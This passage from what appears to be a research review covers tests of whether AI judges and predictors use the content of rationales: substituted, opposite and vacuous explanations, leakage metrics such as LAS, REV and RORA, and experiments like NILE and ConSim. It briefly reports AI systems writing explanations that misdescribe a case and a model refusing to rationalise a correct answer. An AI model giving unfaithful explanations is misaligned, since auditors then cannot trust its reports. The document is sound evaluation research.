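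Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, give some evidence that it matters which model writes a rationale. They asked GPT-5-mini to predict how a smaller model would answer a question about a Wikipedia passage, given that model's answer to a different question on the same passage. Adding Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning from the other question raised exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points when Llama was the model to predict, and by an average of 18.2 points when the target was another model. Most, but not all, of the benefit therefore carried over between models. If the donor rationales in a substitution test come from a different model, a few points of any fall in recovery may be due to the change of author.

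### Arguing the other verdict without inventing facts

For an opposite rationale, the tester gives the author model the same file, says that the verdict was "allowed", and asks for an explanation in the usual format using only facts from the file. Presenting the verdict as settled helps because a model asked to play devil's advocate may write "one could argue that", and the judge would then see a less confident text as well as a different argument.

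Models can generally write substitute rationales that are fluent and on topic. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) measured how much new, relevant support a rationale adds for the answer it accompanies, whether or not that answer is right. For GPT-3 and LaMDA, two large models of the time, the rationales for wrong answers to common-sense questions scored about as well as those for right ones. But a model sometimes refuses to write the rationale. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to explain why the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. It replied that it could offer no rationale because the answer was inaccurate, although the question was about the wall's length and the answer was correct. A tester has to find and remove such replies.

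Invented facts are the commoner trap. A first draft of the opposite rationale for the housing family might read:

> The file lists net family assets of $62,000. This is below the $100,000 ceiling, and the household meets every other condition. The application therefore succeeds.

The draft is fluent and on topic, and anyone who reads it alone will identify the intended verdict. But the file lists $130,000, so a judge that checks the figure will reject the draft. The version in the table fixes this by stating only true facts, namely that the income is below its limit and the history is clean. Its error is to treat these two necessary conditions as sufficient.

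The repair is partial, because a judge model that can apply the rules can still detect that the text leaves out the assets. Opposite rationales work best on cases with reasonable arguments on both sides, such as whether a past eviction was serious enough to count against a family. If someone who knows the rules can immediately refute the opposite rationale, the tester should score that case separately.

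### What each kind of scrambling destroys

Reordering the sentences of the housing rationale only misplaces the word "therefore", so the tester learns very little if recovery does not drop.

Reordering the words does more damage. The reordered version in the table doesn't show which figure is the ceiling and which is the family's own, although the judge can use the file to help match $130,000 to the assets.

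Longer rationales can also have their steps reordered. Suppose an explanation works out the family's income in stages: wages of $2,300 a month come to $27,600 a year, child support adds $3,400, and the total of $31,000 is below the limit. Each step is still a readable sentence after reordering, but it no longer builds on the one before it. If every step states its own result, however, the reader can still follow the reasoning. Reordering is therefore a fair test only where later steps use phrases like "this total" or "that amount", which the reader can't understand without the earlier steps.

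When recovery falls on scrambled words, a useful control is to scramble the opposite rationale in the same way. Both texts are equally garbled, but one contains "fails" and the other "succeeds". If the judge answers "not allowed" much more often with the scrambled original, it is using information from the words that remain. If recovery falls by the same amount with both, the garbling is more likely the cause of the drop.

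### A rationale with no reason in it

A vacuous rationale restates the case and the verdict and gives no reason. The one in the table lists everything the office considered without identifying what counted against the family.

Chen and colleagues generated vacuous rationales automatically as a baseline for REV. For common-sense questions, a language model merged the question and its answer into a single statement. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", it produced "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For pairs of sentences, the researchers filled in a template saying that one sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the other. Another model then paraphrased the result so that the scoring models could not just learn the template. A tester who writes 200 vacuous housing rationales needs to paraphrase them too, or the judge may come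 to recognise the stock wording.

REV itself compares two predictions of the label:

REV = log P(label, given the rationale and the vacuous text) − log P(label, given the vacuous text alone)

A rationale that adds nothing scores about zero, and one that points to a different label scores below zero.

Vacuous rationales show how much of a judge's improvement comes from the stated verdict and how much from the reasons. Judge B, from the earlier example, recovered 90% of verdicts with true rationales and should recover about 69% with none. If it also scores 90% with vacuous rationales, the stated verdict accounts for the whole improvement. If it scores 75%, most of the improvement came from something in the reasons. Adding vacuous rationales that announce the other verdict shows how far the judge will follow a verdict stated without support.

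Chen and colleagues also tried sentences that contain the right label but have no bearing on the question. They took these sentences from a database of general knowledge for 250 questions. For a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, the answer was "bark" and the sentence was "Bark is covering." These sentences averaged 0.26 on REV, against 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions. A housing equivalent would be "Many applications for public housing fail each year." It contains the word "fail" without applying it to this family, so it can identify a judge that only looks for that word.

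### Why hiding the verdict words is not enough

Deleting "denied", "fails" and similar words from every rationale usually doesn't prevent label leakage, because the remaining text still implies the verdict. The deletion is easy, though, and it forces the judge to draw the conclusion itself.

The grammar around a blank can reveal what was removed. Deleting "does not" from "the family does not meet the asset limit" leaves "the family [blank] meet the asset limit". A positive sentence would use "meets", so the missing words must include a negation. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models could exploit clues of this kind.

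Deleting "denied" from a rationale may still leave words that reveal the verdict, such as "barred", "exceeds" or "unfortunately". Renaming the verdicts does not solve this. Poché and colleagues studied prompts that call the possible answers "Class_1" and "Class_2", so an observer has to learn from examples which is which. They showed that explanations can reveal the hidden names, and they point out that removing the names from the explanations would still leave synonyms and descriptions that reveal them.

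The form of an argument also reveals which decision it supports. Under the housing rules, one failed condition is enough for a refusal, while an approval requires showing that every condition is met. Refusals will therefore tend to cite one fact and approvals several. A judge could learn to tell them apart by form, even after every word that signals the decision has been removed. When Kumar and Talukdar met this problem in their trained network, they added training examples that paired a case with wrong explanations of the same form.

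It is usually better to hold leakage constant than to try to remove it. Same-verdict donors do this, because they leak "not allowed" about as strongly as the original does. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend that simulatability studies include an explanation that only leaks the label, to see how high it scores.

### Two earlier corrections for leakage

Before language models could act as judges straight from a prompt, researchers tried to correct the scores for leakage instead. The best-known correction is Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability, or LAS, which Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their observer makes three predictions for each case: from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it names the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking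 explanations and take the plain average:

LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking cases + gain among non-leaking cases)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Among those 90 cases, the observer is right 60 times without the explanation and 90 times with it, a gain of 33 points. Among the other 10, the observer is right 5 times without it and 6 times with it, a gain of 10 points. The ordinary gain over all 100 cases is 31 points, but LAS is about 22 because it weights the two groups equally.

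This correction can reverse the assessment of a system's explanations. On the sentence-pair task, one system's explanations let the observer recover 93.7% of its answers, but it scored −15.8 on LAS. Its explanations tended to mislead the observer when they did not give the answer away.

LAS has three weaknesses here. First, the leakage label is rough. When three of the researchers played the observer on 600 items, they could name the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking. Second, the label also counts an explanation as leaking when its reasons settle the answer. Third, the smaller of the leaking and non-leaking groups can be tiny. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, as in e-SNLI, changing the result for one non-leaking explanation moves LAS by 17 points.

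If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because one of its averages has no cases. Jiang and colleagues encountered this when they tested several measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background facts. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human rationale is that he is a person and people can ride horses. They also scored the same rationale with the answer added, a vacuous restatement, and the answer alone. A good measure should give similar scores to the two versions with real content and much lower scores to the other two.

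| Measure | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Vacuous | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, no correction | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. LAS scores the vacuous text above the human rationale, and Chen and colleagues also found that vacuous rationales scored highly on LAS. REV was designed to penalise vacuous text, but it gives its highest score to the bare answer. Jiang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to REV's baseline, which already contains the label, so a good rationale may add little to it. REV's scoring models also receive the vacuous text in place of the original question, and in one experiment a "rationale" that only repeated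 the question scored 0.436.

RORA, Jiang and colleagues' own measure, is the only one in the table that behaves as intended. It works in three stages:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, because it is too simple to follow an argument.
2. A second model rewrites only those words, once for each possible label, so that every case has versions leaking "yes" and versions leaking "no".
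3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for using any signal whose link to the correct label changes between them. The leaked words now point both ways, so it learns to disregard them.

The score is the log-probability this evaluator assigns to the correct label when it has the rationale, minus the log-probability assigned by a model that sees only the question. On individual rationales, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA does not consider whether a rationale is true.

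Neither RORA nor LAS replaces substitution. RORA scores a rationale by training a new evaluator to ignore leaks, whereas an auditor wants to know what an existing judge does when the leaks are present. A prompted judge can make the three predictions LAS needs, but a high score would not show that the judge compared the reasons with the file. RORA's first stage is still useful for writing substitutes, because a simple classifier trained on the original rationales will identify the words that reveal each verdict, including ones a person would miss.

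### Checks before the judge sees anything

Readers who see only the substitute rationale should be able to identify the verdict it is meant to support about as often as they can for original rationales. These readers can be people or a model other than the judge. If half of them read an opposite rationale as a refusal, it will produce a low follow rate even if the judge reads it closely. When a substitute fails this check, the tester should rewrite it or drop the case from every version of the test, so that all scores are based on the same cases.

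Readers who see an original and a substitute side by side, without the file, should be unable to tell which is which. With 200 pairs, guessing gives between 86 and 114 correct answers about 95% of the time. A trained classifier is a stricter test because it can detect punctuation habits that people overlook. Showing readers the file as well tests how visible the mismatch is between the substitute and the file. They should then be able to spot a re-paired rationale, which was written for another family. If they can't, its reason may also be true of this family.

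A language model can score a text's fluency by the probability it assigns to each word. The tester should compare the full distributions of fluency scores and lengths, because two sets of texts can have the same average even if all the very short texts are in one of them.

Every figure and event in an opposite rationale should appear in the file. The $62,000 draft fails this check, although it passes all the checks above.

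Recovery should stay the same when the judge reads a paraphrase of the true rationale. If it falls by five points, five points of any later fall may come from rewording alone.

That last check matters because wording can affect a model even when the meaning stays the same. In one condition, von Recum and colleagues had a different model paraphrase all of the reasoning written so far. They checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand to confirm that they kept the original meaning, but the models still solved fewer problems afterwards. The paraphrases had removed phrases such as "Hmm, let me break this down", and expressions of doubt like these seem to help models catch their own errors. These models were continuing their own work, and a judge reading someone else's reasons may be less sensitive to tone. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured separately for each judge.

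Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. They picked out the part of a passage that had most influenced a model's answer and presented it to GPT-5-mini in two ways. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised exact-match accuracy by about 14 points on average over three models. When GPT-4o-mini turned the selected evidence into a more fluent explanation, the gain was about 2 points. But GPT-4o-mini had to fit everything into one concise sentence, so it may also have lost detail. A paraphrase control can lose detail in the same way, so the tester should check that the rewrite kept every fact and figure before attributing a drop to style.

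A paraphrase result also needs a margin of error. If the tester hopes to detect a six-point effect of opposite rationales, the interval around the paraphrase effect should exclude a six-point fall. Chan and colleagues got the desired contrast when they edited labels used as minimal rationales in e-SNLI. One of their measures moved by less than a tenth of a point when the edits kept the meaning and by about 41 points when the edits changed it.

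### The objection from unnatural input

Even a polished substitute conflicts with the case file, whereas a judge normally sees rationales that fit their cases. The judge's behaviour in a substitution test may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary rationales.

Part of the answer is that AI systems do write explanations that misdescribe the case, as READER did with the cat-food review, so the situation is not so odd. An auditor needs a judge that can handle such explanations.

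The rest of the answer is to compare texts that are equally odd. Same-verdict and other-verdict donors both come from the wrong file, so both conflict with the file being judged. If the judge recovers 88% of verdicts with one kind and 30% with the other, that conflict cannot easily explain the gap. The judge must be responding at least to which verdict the text supports.

A similar comparison can test whether the judge responds to the reasons. It uses the refusal over home ownership, which made a bad donor earlier. Like the refusal over income, this one comes from another family's file and says that the application fails. But this family owns a home and does not have a high income, so the reason about home ownership is true and the one about income is false. The tester can run both donors on many such files, choosing ones where the judge does poorly without a rationale. If recovery is clearly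 higher with the true reason, the difference can't be explained by leakage or by the text coming from another file, and the most likely explanation is that the judge compared the reason with the file.

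## Experiments that re-pair explanations and cases in trained classifiers

Much of the evidence on re-pairing comes from small neural networks trained for a single task. These networks are poor stand-ins for modern judge models, but researchers control their training. They can train two copies on data that differ in one detail, then use a swap test to see what effect that detail had.

### Wrong questions and wrong pictures

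The idea predates its use with rationales. In a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model is supposed to need both a passage and a question to answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on corrupted copies of five benchmarks. Some copies kept each passage and its answer but paired them with a random question, and others replaced the passage with random text.

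Several benchmarks required little reading. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, models got more than half the answers right without the real question. On the Children's Book Test, where the model fills in a missing word, one model was better at verbs without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). CNN, a benchmark built from news stories, required much more reading. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the real question and to 25.6% without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton think this may be because CNN hides people's names, so a model can't use what it remembers about them.

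The problem persisted in stronger models. *STARC* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a later language model, could guess nearly half the answers in the RACE benchmark without the passage, and 40% from the answer options alone.

These experiments retrained the models on the corrupted data, so they measure how much information a benchmark reveals. To find out what information a trained system uses, the experimenter has to change its input without retraining it. Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, did this with three systems that translate image captions from English to German and receive the image along with the caption. Elliott shuffled the images among 1,014 captions five times and compared the translations with those made from the correct images.

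The system with the highest score on Meteor, a measure of similarity to a human translation, scored 57.3 with either the right or the wrong image. With the wrong image, a second system's score fell from 57.0 to 56.8, a tiny but statistically significant difference, and the third's fell from 55.0 to 53.3. In one of the third system's translations with the wrong image, a man wearing Mardi Gras beads was said to be wearing a Hawaiian shirt.

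Elliott also measured the probability that each system gave to the human translation. On this measure, the first system did respond to the images and the second did not. Only the third responded on both measures, which may explain why two systems are described as image-sensitive in the paper's text but only one in Elliott's abstract in the conference record. The system that used the images most also translated worst, so a swap test measures how much a system depends on an input, not whether that dependence helps.

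### NILE: a network that needs explanations but barely reads them

Kumar and Talukdar ran the same kind of test on written explanations. Their system, NILE, is the sentence-pair network that needed explanations but made little use of their content.

Kumar and Talukdar wanted explanations that could affect the answer. They argue that a model writing a single explanation of the correct label must first determine that label, and that the form of the explanation then reveals it. Their system, NILE, instead has three generators, one per label. Each is a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on human explanations of its label from e-SNLI. For every pair of sentences, each generator writes an explanation supporting its label, and another network, the processor, chooses among them.

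For the invented pair "A man plays guitar on stage" and "A man is asleep", the contradiction generator might write "A man cannot play guitar and sleep at the same time." The implication generator has to justify a false claim, so it might write "Playing guitar is a way of sleeping." A processor that reads the content would prefer the first explanation because it is true.

But "cannot" and "at the same time" already mark the text as a contradiction explanation, which is enough for the shortcut that Kumar and Talukdar suspect. The processor can check the two sentences for a contradiction by itself, do the same for the other labels and pick the label that fits best. "A dog cannot run and sit at the same time" would work just as well for this shortcut.

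Kumar and Talukdar built three versions of the processor. The first scores each explanation separately. The second also lets evidence against implication count towards contradiction, and evidence against contradiction count towards implication. The third reads all three explanations as one text. They then deleted the explanations or replaced each with a random one written for the same label but a different pair of sentences.

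| Processor | Trained on mismatched pairs? | Intact | Explanations deleted | Explanations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each separately | No | 91.6% | 33.8% | 88.1% |
| Also counts evidence against | No | 91.6% | 33.8% | 89.6% |
| Reads all three as one text | No | 91.7% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| Scores each separately | Yes | 91.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |
| Also counts evidence against | Yes | 91.2% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

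The 33.8% results from scoring each explanation separately, which makes the explanation the only difference between the inputs for the three labels. Without explanations, the three inputs get identical scores, so the choice of label is arbitrary. This would happen whether the processor weighed every word or only recognised "cannot". Deletion therefore gives identical results for the versions trained with and without mismatched pairs, although swapping explanations separates them by more than 50 points.

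In the version that reads all three explanations together, the two tests disagree in the opposite direction. This version can ignore the explanations, and deleting them lowers its score by only half a point, while swapping them lowers it by 3.2 points. A tester who tried only deletion would therefore conclude that the explanations have almost no effect. A likely reason for the difference is that the processor works from the sentences when an explanation is missing, whereas a wrong explanation can mislead it.

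Erasing the sentences and keeping the explanations is no more reliable. When Kumar and Talukdar did this after training, a processor that scored each explanation separately fell to 69.4%. But a processor of the same design trained without the sentences reached 84.7%, perhaps partly because it had learned to tell true statements from false ones. The erasure greatly understated how much information the explanations held.

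### Training on mismatched pairs

To fix this, Kumar and Talukdar made the shortcut fail during training. For a pair of sentences labelled as a contradiction, they added contradiction explanations taken at random from other pairs, and trained the processor to score the real explanation higher. All of these explanations have the same form, so the processor can no longer use form to pick the right one. Accuracy with intact explanations hardly changed, though on sentences from sources outside the training data it fell by about two points (from 74.8% to 72.9% in the version that scores explanations separately).

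The fall from 91.3% to 35.3% under swapping shows that the retrained processor can detect when an explanation belongs to another pair, but not how it does so. A random explanation usually concerns a different subject, so the processor could be checking only whether the explanation and the sentences share words such as "guitar", then using the old shortcut if they do. If none of the three explanations passed this check, all would get low scores and the choice would be close to random, as the experiment found. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix may leave room for other biases. Swapping in explanations about the same subject, such as "A man cannot play guitar and sing at the same time", would be a harder test.

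Later training methods spoil or replace the rationale in other ways. In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a large language model writes a rationale for each possible answer and a small model chooses an answer. During training, the researchers sometimes hide the rationales from the small model and sometimes replace some of the words in them at random, and in both cases they train it to be less confident. This discourages it from answering with full confidence on the question alone. But the random words garble the text, which a model can detect without following the argument, whereas NILE's mismatched explanations are fluent.

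In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to follow a rationale even when it leads to a wrong answer. They prompted a larger model to write rationales for wrong answers presented as correct, then trained the small model to give those answers when it received these counterfactual rationales. Afterwards, the small model's own rationales predicted its answers better, and its task accuracy was comparable. However, a keyword in the training input marked the counterfactual rationales, so the model could have learned to follow them only when the keyword was present.

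A judge trained like NILE learns to discount a rationale that doesn't fit the case, whereas one trained like SCOTT learns to follow any rationale it is given. The SCOTT-style judge might well accept the false claim that the housing family has only $62,000. It would be a bad auditor despite its high follow rate. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning. It penalises a model whose answer stays the same after a key operator in its working changes, for example from plus to minus.

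### FRAME: when the simulator already knows the answer

NILE's processor had to choose the correct label. Chan and colleagues trained networks to predict the label that another model had chosen, which is closer to the judge's job. They measured the simulatability gain with two networks, one that sees only the case and one that also sees a rationale.

To test the gain itself, they used the bare predicted label as a rationale and required three things of a good measure, which they call axioms:

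1. The bare label should score higher than any other rationale.
2. The score should stay the same when an edit preserves the label's meaning, and change when an edit alters it.
3. The bare label should score about the same however accurate the explained model is.

An "equivalent" edit preserves meaning. It might replace "contradiction" with a sentence saying that the two statements conflict. In multiple-choice questions, it puts a stock sentence before the answer saying that the answer is correct. A contrastive edit replaces the label with a different one chosen at random, so it is like an opposite rationale without the argument.

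The main comparison was between pretrained simulators, which had already learned from large amounts of general text, and simulators that started from random settings. On e-SNLI, the bare label raised accuracy by 9 points for the pretrained pair and by 55 points for the pair without pretraining. The label was equally informative in both experiments, but the pretrained network could presumably predict most labels from the sentences alone, so its accuracy had little room to improve.

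Pretraining also made the score depend on whether the explained model was right. With pretrained simulators, the bare label's score differed by 33 points between cases the model had answered correctly and cases it had got wrong, compared with about 2 points without pretraining. Pretrained simulators may predict the correct answer from their own knowledge, which matches the model's label only when the model is right. The label would then look much more useful on the model's mistakes, although it reveals the same amount in both cases. Chan and colleagues describe this effect as pretraining muddling the signal.

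Removing a simulator's prior knowledge doesn't always improve its performance on the second axiom. On e-SNLI, the measure without pretraining moved by 41 points under contrastive edits, while its pretrained counterpart moved by only 5. But on two versions of CoS-E, the largest response, more than 80 points, came from pretrained simulators that had learned to predict the correct answers instead of the model's answers. The simulators without pretraining moved by about 26 points.

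Chan and colleagues also tried to stop people from using prior knowledge. Five annotators predicted a model's answers to 50 common-sense questions, once in plain English and once with every letter moved one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". In the cipher version, they had to learn from examples how the model's answers related to the text. The bare label improved their accuracy by 52 points in English and 72 in cipher. Without a rationale, their confidence on a four-point scale was 2.9 in English and 1.1 in cipher.

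A tester can't do the equivalent with a prompted judge, because the judge's knowledge comes from the same training that lets it read a rationale. Chan and colleagues themselves conclude that research should move beyond this type of score, partly because a bare label gets top marks despite revealing little about anyone's reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

Ananthula and Kumarappan tested rationales using both the model's internal representations and its answers. In their simplest task, each example has one of eight hidden states, which determines both a short rationale and the claim the model must state after it. A small classifier predicts the claim from the model's internal representation of the rationale. The researchers normally train the model and the classifier together, but they train the baseline model without the classifier's feedback.

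The baseline's classifier followed swapped rationales in only 6.25% of cases, in a version where the rationales for different states shared about half their words. That figure covers only the classifier, and the claims the model wrote were right every time. The figure may also be unfairly low, because the paper describes no separate training for the classifier, and an untrained one would do badly whatever the representation contained.

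In a larger run, which offers more direct evidence, the baseline's written claims never followed the swapped rationale, although it still stated the right claim on every ordinary example. It had evidently found the answer elsewhere in its input. But the rationale did have some effect. When Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the internal representation of one rationale with that of another, the baseline's claim followed the substituted representation 31% of the time, compared with 73% to 89% for the jointly trained models.

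They also ran a re-pairing control, matching each rationale with a claim drawn at random from the eight. Accuracy fell to between about 8% and 17%, close to the chance level of 12.5%. They take this as evidence that the classifier reads the rationale's content rather than memorising surface patterns, but any classifier would score near chance because a randomly drawn claim can't be predicted. One that had memorised every stock phrase would also score about 12.5%, as the baseline did. Similarly, if a tester kept the housing rationales and decided each verdict by tossing a coin, every judge would be right about half the time. The control can reveal a fault in the scoring, such as an answer leaking into the input, but it can't distinguish reading from pattern-matching. A test that does so has to keep the correct answer fixed while changing the rationale.

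The swaps in their Lean experiment are more informative. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each example contains a theorem, a proposed proof, a short rationale and a claim about whether Lean accepts the proof. In 100 of the 200 test swaps, a correct proof came with a rationale for rejection. For instance, a valid proof that *p* and *q* are both true might come with the objection that proving *p* alone is not enough. In the other 100, a broken proof came with the rationale that everything matched.

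A classifier that read only the rationale's representation followed the rationale in 100% of the swaps and the proof in 1%. A classifier that read only the proof did the reverse. More surprisingly, a classifier that read the whole sequence followed the rationale 99.5% of the time, even though the proof in that sequence contained evidence that the rationale was wrong.

This result is a follow rate near 100% in the terms of a substitution test, but it shouldn't be called careful reading. The objection about proving *p* alone describes a proof that isn't there, so a judge that checked would dismiss it. The rationales also came from small pools of stock sentences, with four paraphrases for each kind of correct proof and five for each kind of error. A classifier trained on 1,000 such examples could learn which sentences go with "accept" and which with "reject". The swaps show which part of the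 input the classifier responds to, but not whether it responds to the argument or to familiar wording.

The results were much weaker with ordinary language. FEVER is a benchmark in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Ananthula and Kumarappan kept the claim fixed and swapped the evidence. In a version of GPT-2 trained on 50,000 examples, a classifier given only the evidence followed the new evidence 46% of the time and kept the original label 23% of the time. A classifier also given the claim was 84% accurate on ordinary examples, compared with 44% for the evidence-only classifier, but it followed the new evidence only 34% of the time and kept the original label 45% of the time. A claim's wording often predicts its label, so the more accurate classifier was less affected by the evidence.

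### From small networks to prompted judges

NILE's two versions differ only in whether they were trained on mismatched pairs, so Kumar and Talukdar could identify why one barely reacted to swapped explanations. A tester who finds the same pattern in a commercial judge model usually can't retrain it to find the cause.

These percentages don't carry over to prompted judges. NILE's networks learned from about 532,000 examples, which was plenty to pick up the typical form of a contradiction explanation. A prompted judge may have had no examples of a housing office's explanations, so it has had less chance to learn their peculiarities. But it has already learned what "denied" means, and perhaps the housing rules too, so it has different shortcuts available and a much stronger prior.

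A prompted judge should not be expected to fall to chance when given a mismatched rationale, because it can set the rationale aside and still score well above chance from the case file alone. NILE's retrained processor did fall to chance, because every label's score had to pass through an explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, explanations from other datasets lowered accuracy but did not make it collapse.

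## Experiments with language models that predict another model's answers

A prompted language model needs no special training to read an explanation, so researchers can test far stronger readers than NILE's small networks. In the studies below, the reader predicts a verdict rather than recovering one. This reader, or predictor, sees how another model decided one or more cases, with explanations, and then predicts that model's answer on a new case that has no explanation. In the housing example, the predictor would learn that the system refused one family because of its assets, and then predict how the system will rule on a different family.

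The design prevents the simplest kind of label leakage because the new case comes without an explanation. But a true explanation of one case can point to the wrong answer on the next, as the housing family's two grounds for refusal showed, so a predictor can read the whole explanation without predicting any better.

### Predicting a classifier from its class names

Poché and colleagues extended ConSim, a protocol Poché and others published a year earlier. The models being predicted were text classifiers. One assigned occupations to short biographies, and others labelled the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news stories or the emotion in a short text. For each run, the researchers drew 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly, and used 20 as examples and 20 as test cases. They repeated this with 50 different draws.

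They compared seven prompts, all of which described the task and named the classes:

| Prompt | Labelled examples | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | None | None |
| Examples | 20 | None |
| Concepts | None | Concepts that matter for each class |
| Concepts and examples | 20 | Concepts that matter for each class |
| Concepts for each example | 20 | The same, plus the concepts behind each example's label |
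| Attributions | 20 | The words that most influenced each example's label |
| Rationales | 20 | A written reason for each example's label |

A concept here is a pattern in the classifier's internal activity, and the prompt describes each concept with typical words. The classifiers cannot write, so a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the rationales.

The predictors were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. For the first three, the average score for each prompt was around 0.64 to 0.68. Concepts generally raised the score by one to three points, but written rationales did not reliably raise it. Llama scored lower with every kind of explanation than with none, and four of its five drops were statistically significant.

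Models given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding examples or explanations left most of their predictions unchanged, and the predictions from any two prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time on average.

The predictors were judging the texts for themselves, which is clearest in the IMDB dataset of film reviews. When the prompt gave only the class names, every predictor matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. But whatever the prompt, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, because the classifier was wrong on about half of them. Poché and colleagues also tried telling the predictors to reproduce another classifier's output even when they disagreed with it, but this generally lowered the scores.

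The content of the explanations often seemed to make little difference. In one set of biographies, the classifier chose between dentist, physician and surgeon. One method of extracting concepts described "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", marked as evidence against the class. Another used "D.D.S." and "teeth", marked as evidence for it. Both methods scored 0.712 on this set, averaged over the three concept prompts.

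That comparison differs from a test with an opposite rationale because both descriptions may correctly report something about the classifier. The first method also listed the academic words as evidence for "physician", which helps the predictor somewhat. Averages can also be equal when the answers on individual biographies differ. The result is consistent with the predictors relying on their priors, but a predictor that used both descriptions could also produce it.

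Poché and colleagues caution against concluding that the explanations went unused. They also note that their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently. The predictors had surely seen the tasks in training or could solve them from general knowledge. The clearest gains came in telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where that knowledge helped least.

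Swapping the written rationales between examples with the same label would be a more direct test. The rationales did not raise the scores, but swapping them might still lower the scores, as it did for the version of NILE that could ignore its explanations.

### Why hiding the class names did not solve the problem

To prevent this shortcut, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". A predictor given no examples or explanations should then do no better than chance.

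Poché and colleagues measured how much an explanation can raise the score just by revealing hidden class names. They invented a method called classes-as-concepts, in which the only concept given for each class is the class's own name. When the class names are visible, this adds no information, and the average score was within 0.002 of the score with no explanation. When the names are hidden, the method reveals them by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon", for example. It then scored 0.138 higher than prompts with no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method.

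An explanation of this kind helps the predictor by bringing back the first shortcut. Once the predictor has the information that "Class_0" means "surgeon", it can classify the biographies from its own knowledge, even though the explanation doesn't show why the classifier mistakes some surgeons for physicians. The same would happen in the housing example if a tester renamed the verdicts "Outcome 1" and "Outcome 2" and one explanation revealed that Outcome 1 was a refusal. The predictor could then apply the housing rules without using the explanations' reasons, and the tester would credit the explanations with the improvement.

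### Larger gains when a model explains itself

Mayne and colleagues had predictors forecast the answers of language models that explained their own decisions, and the gains were much larger. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read short profiles and chose between two answers to questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave soon. One of the seven datasets consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

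For most questions, the researchers took the new case from the same dataset and required it to differ from the original in at most two features. For example, a patient might be older and have higher cholesterol but otherwise have the same profile. This gave 7,000 pairs of cases. Five predictors then forecast the model's answer to each new case, once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without. They saw the original question and answer both times.

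For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. This increase of 10.26 points is 35.6% of the possible 28.82 points, a measure called normalised gain.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. These figures slightly understate how much the explanations helped, because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%, so that model's explanations provided nearly half of the possible improvement.

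The gains also depended on the subject. Averaged over the models, they ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

### Replacing a model's reasons with another model's

These gains alone don't show that predictors used the reasons, because any plausible paragraph might help by adding context or by making the predictor more confident that the model would repeat its original answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the top three models from each family, so the substitutes were of high quality.

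| Family to predict | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another family's explanation | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

On average, the gain fell from 33.6% to 30.9%, so roughly nine tenths of it remained. Models' own explanations were still better in every family, by margins too large to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

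Hong and Roth exchanged step-by-step reasoning between models, and their results give a similar proportion. Reasoning from the other two models produced, on average, 87% of the gain from the predicted model's own reasoning for Llama, 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen.

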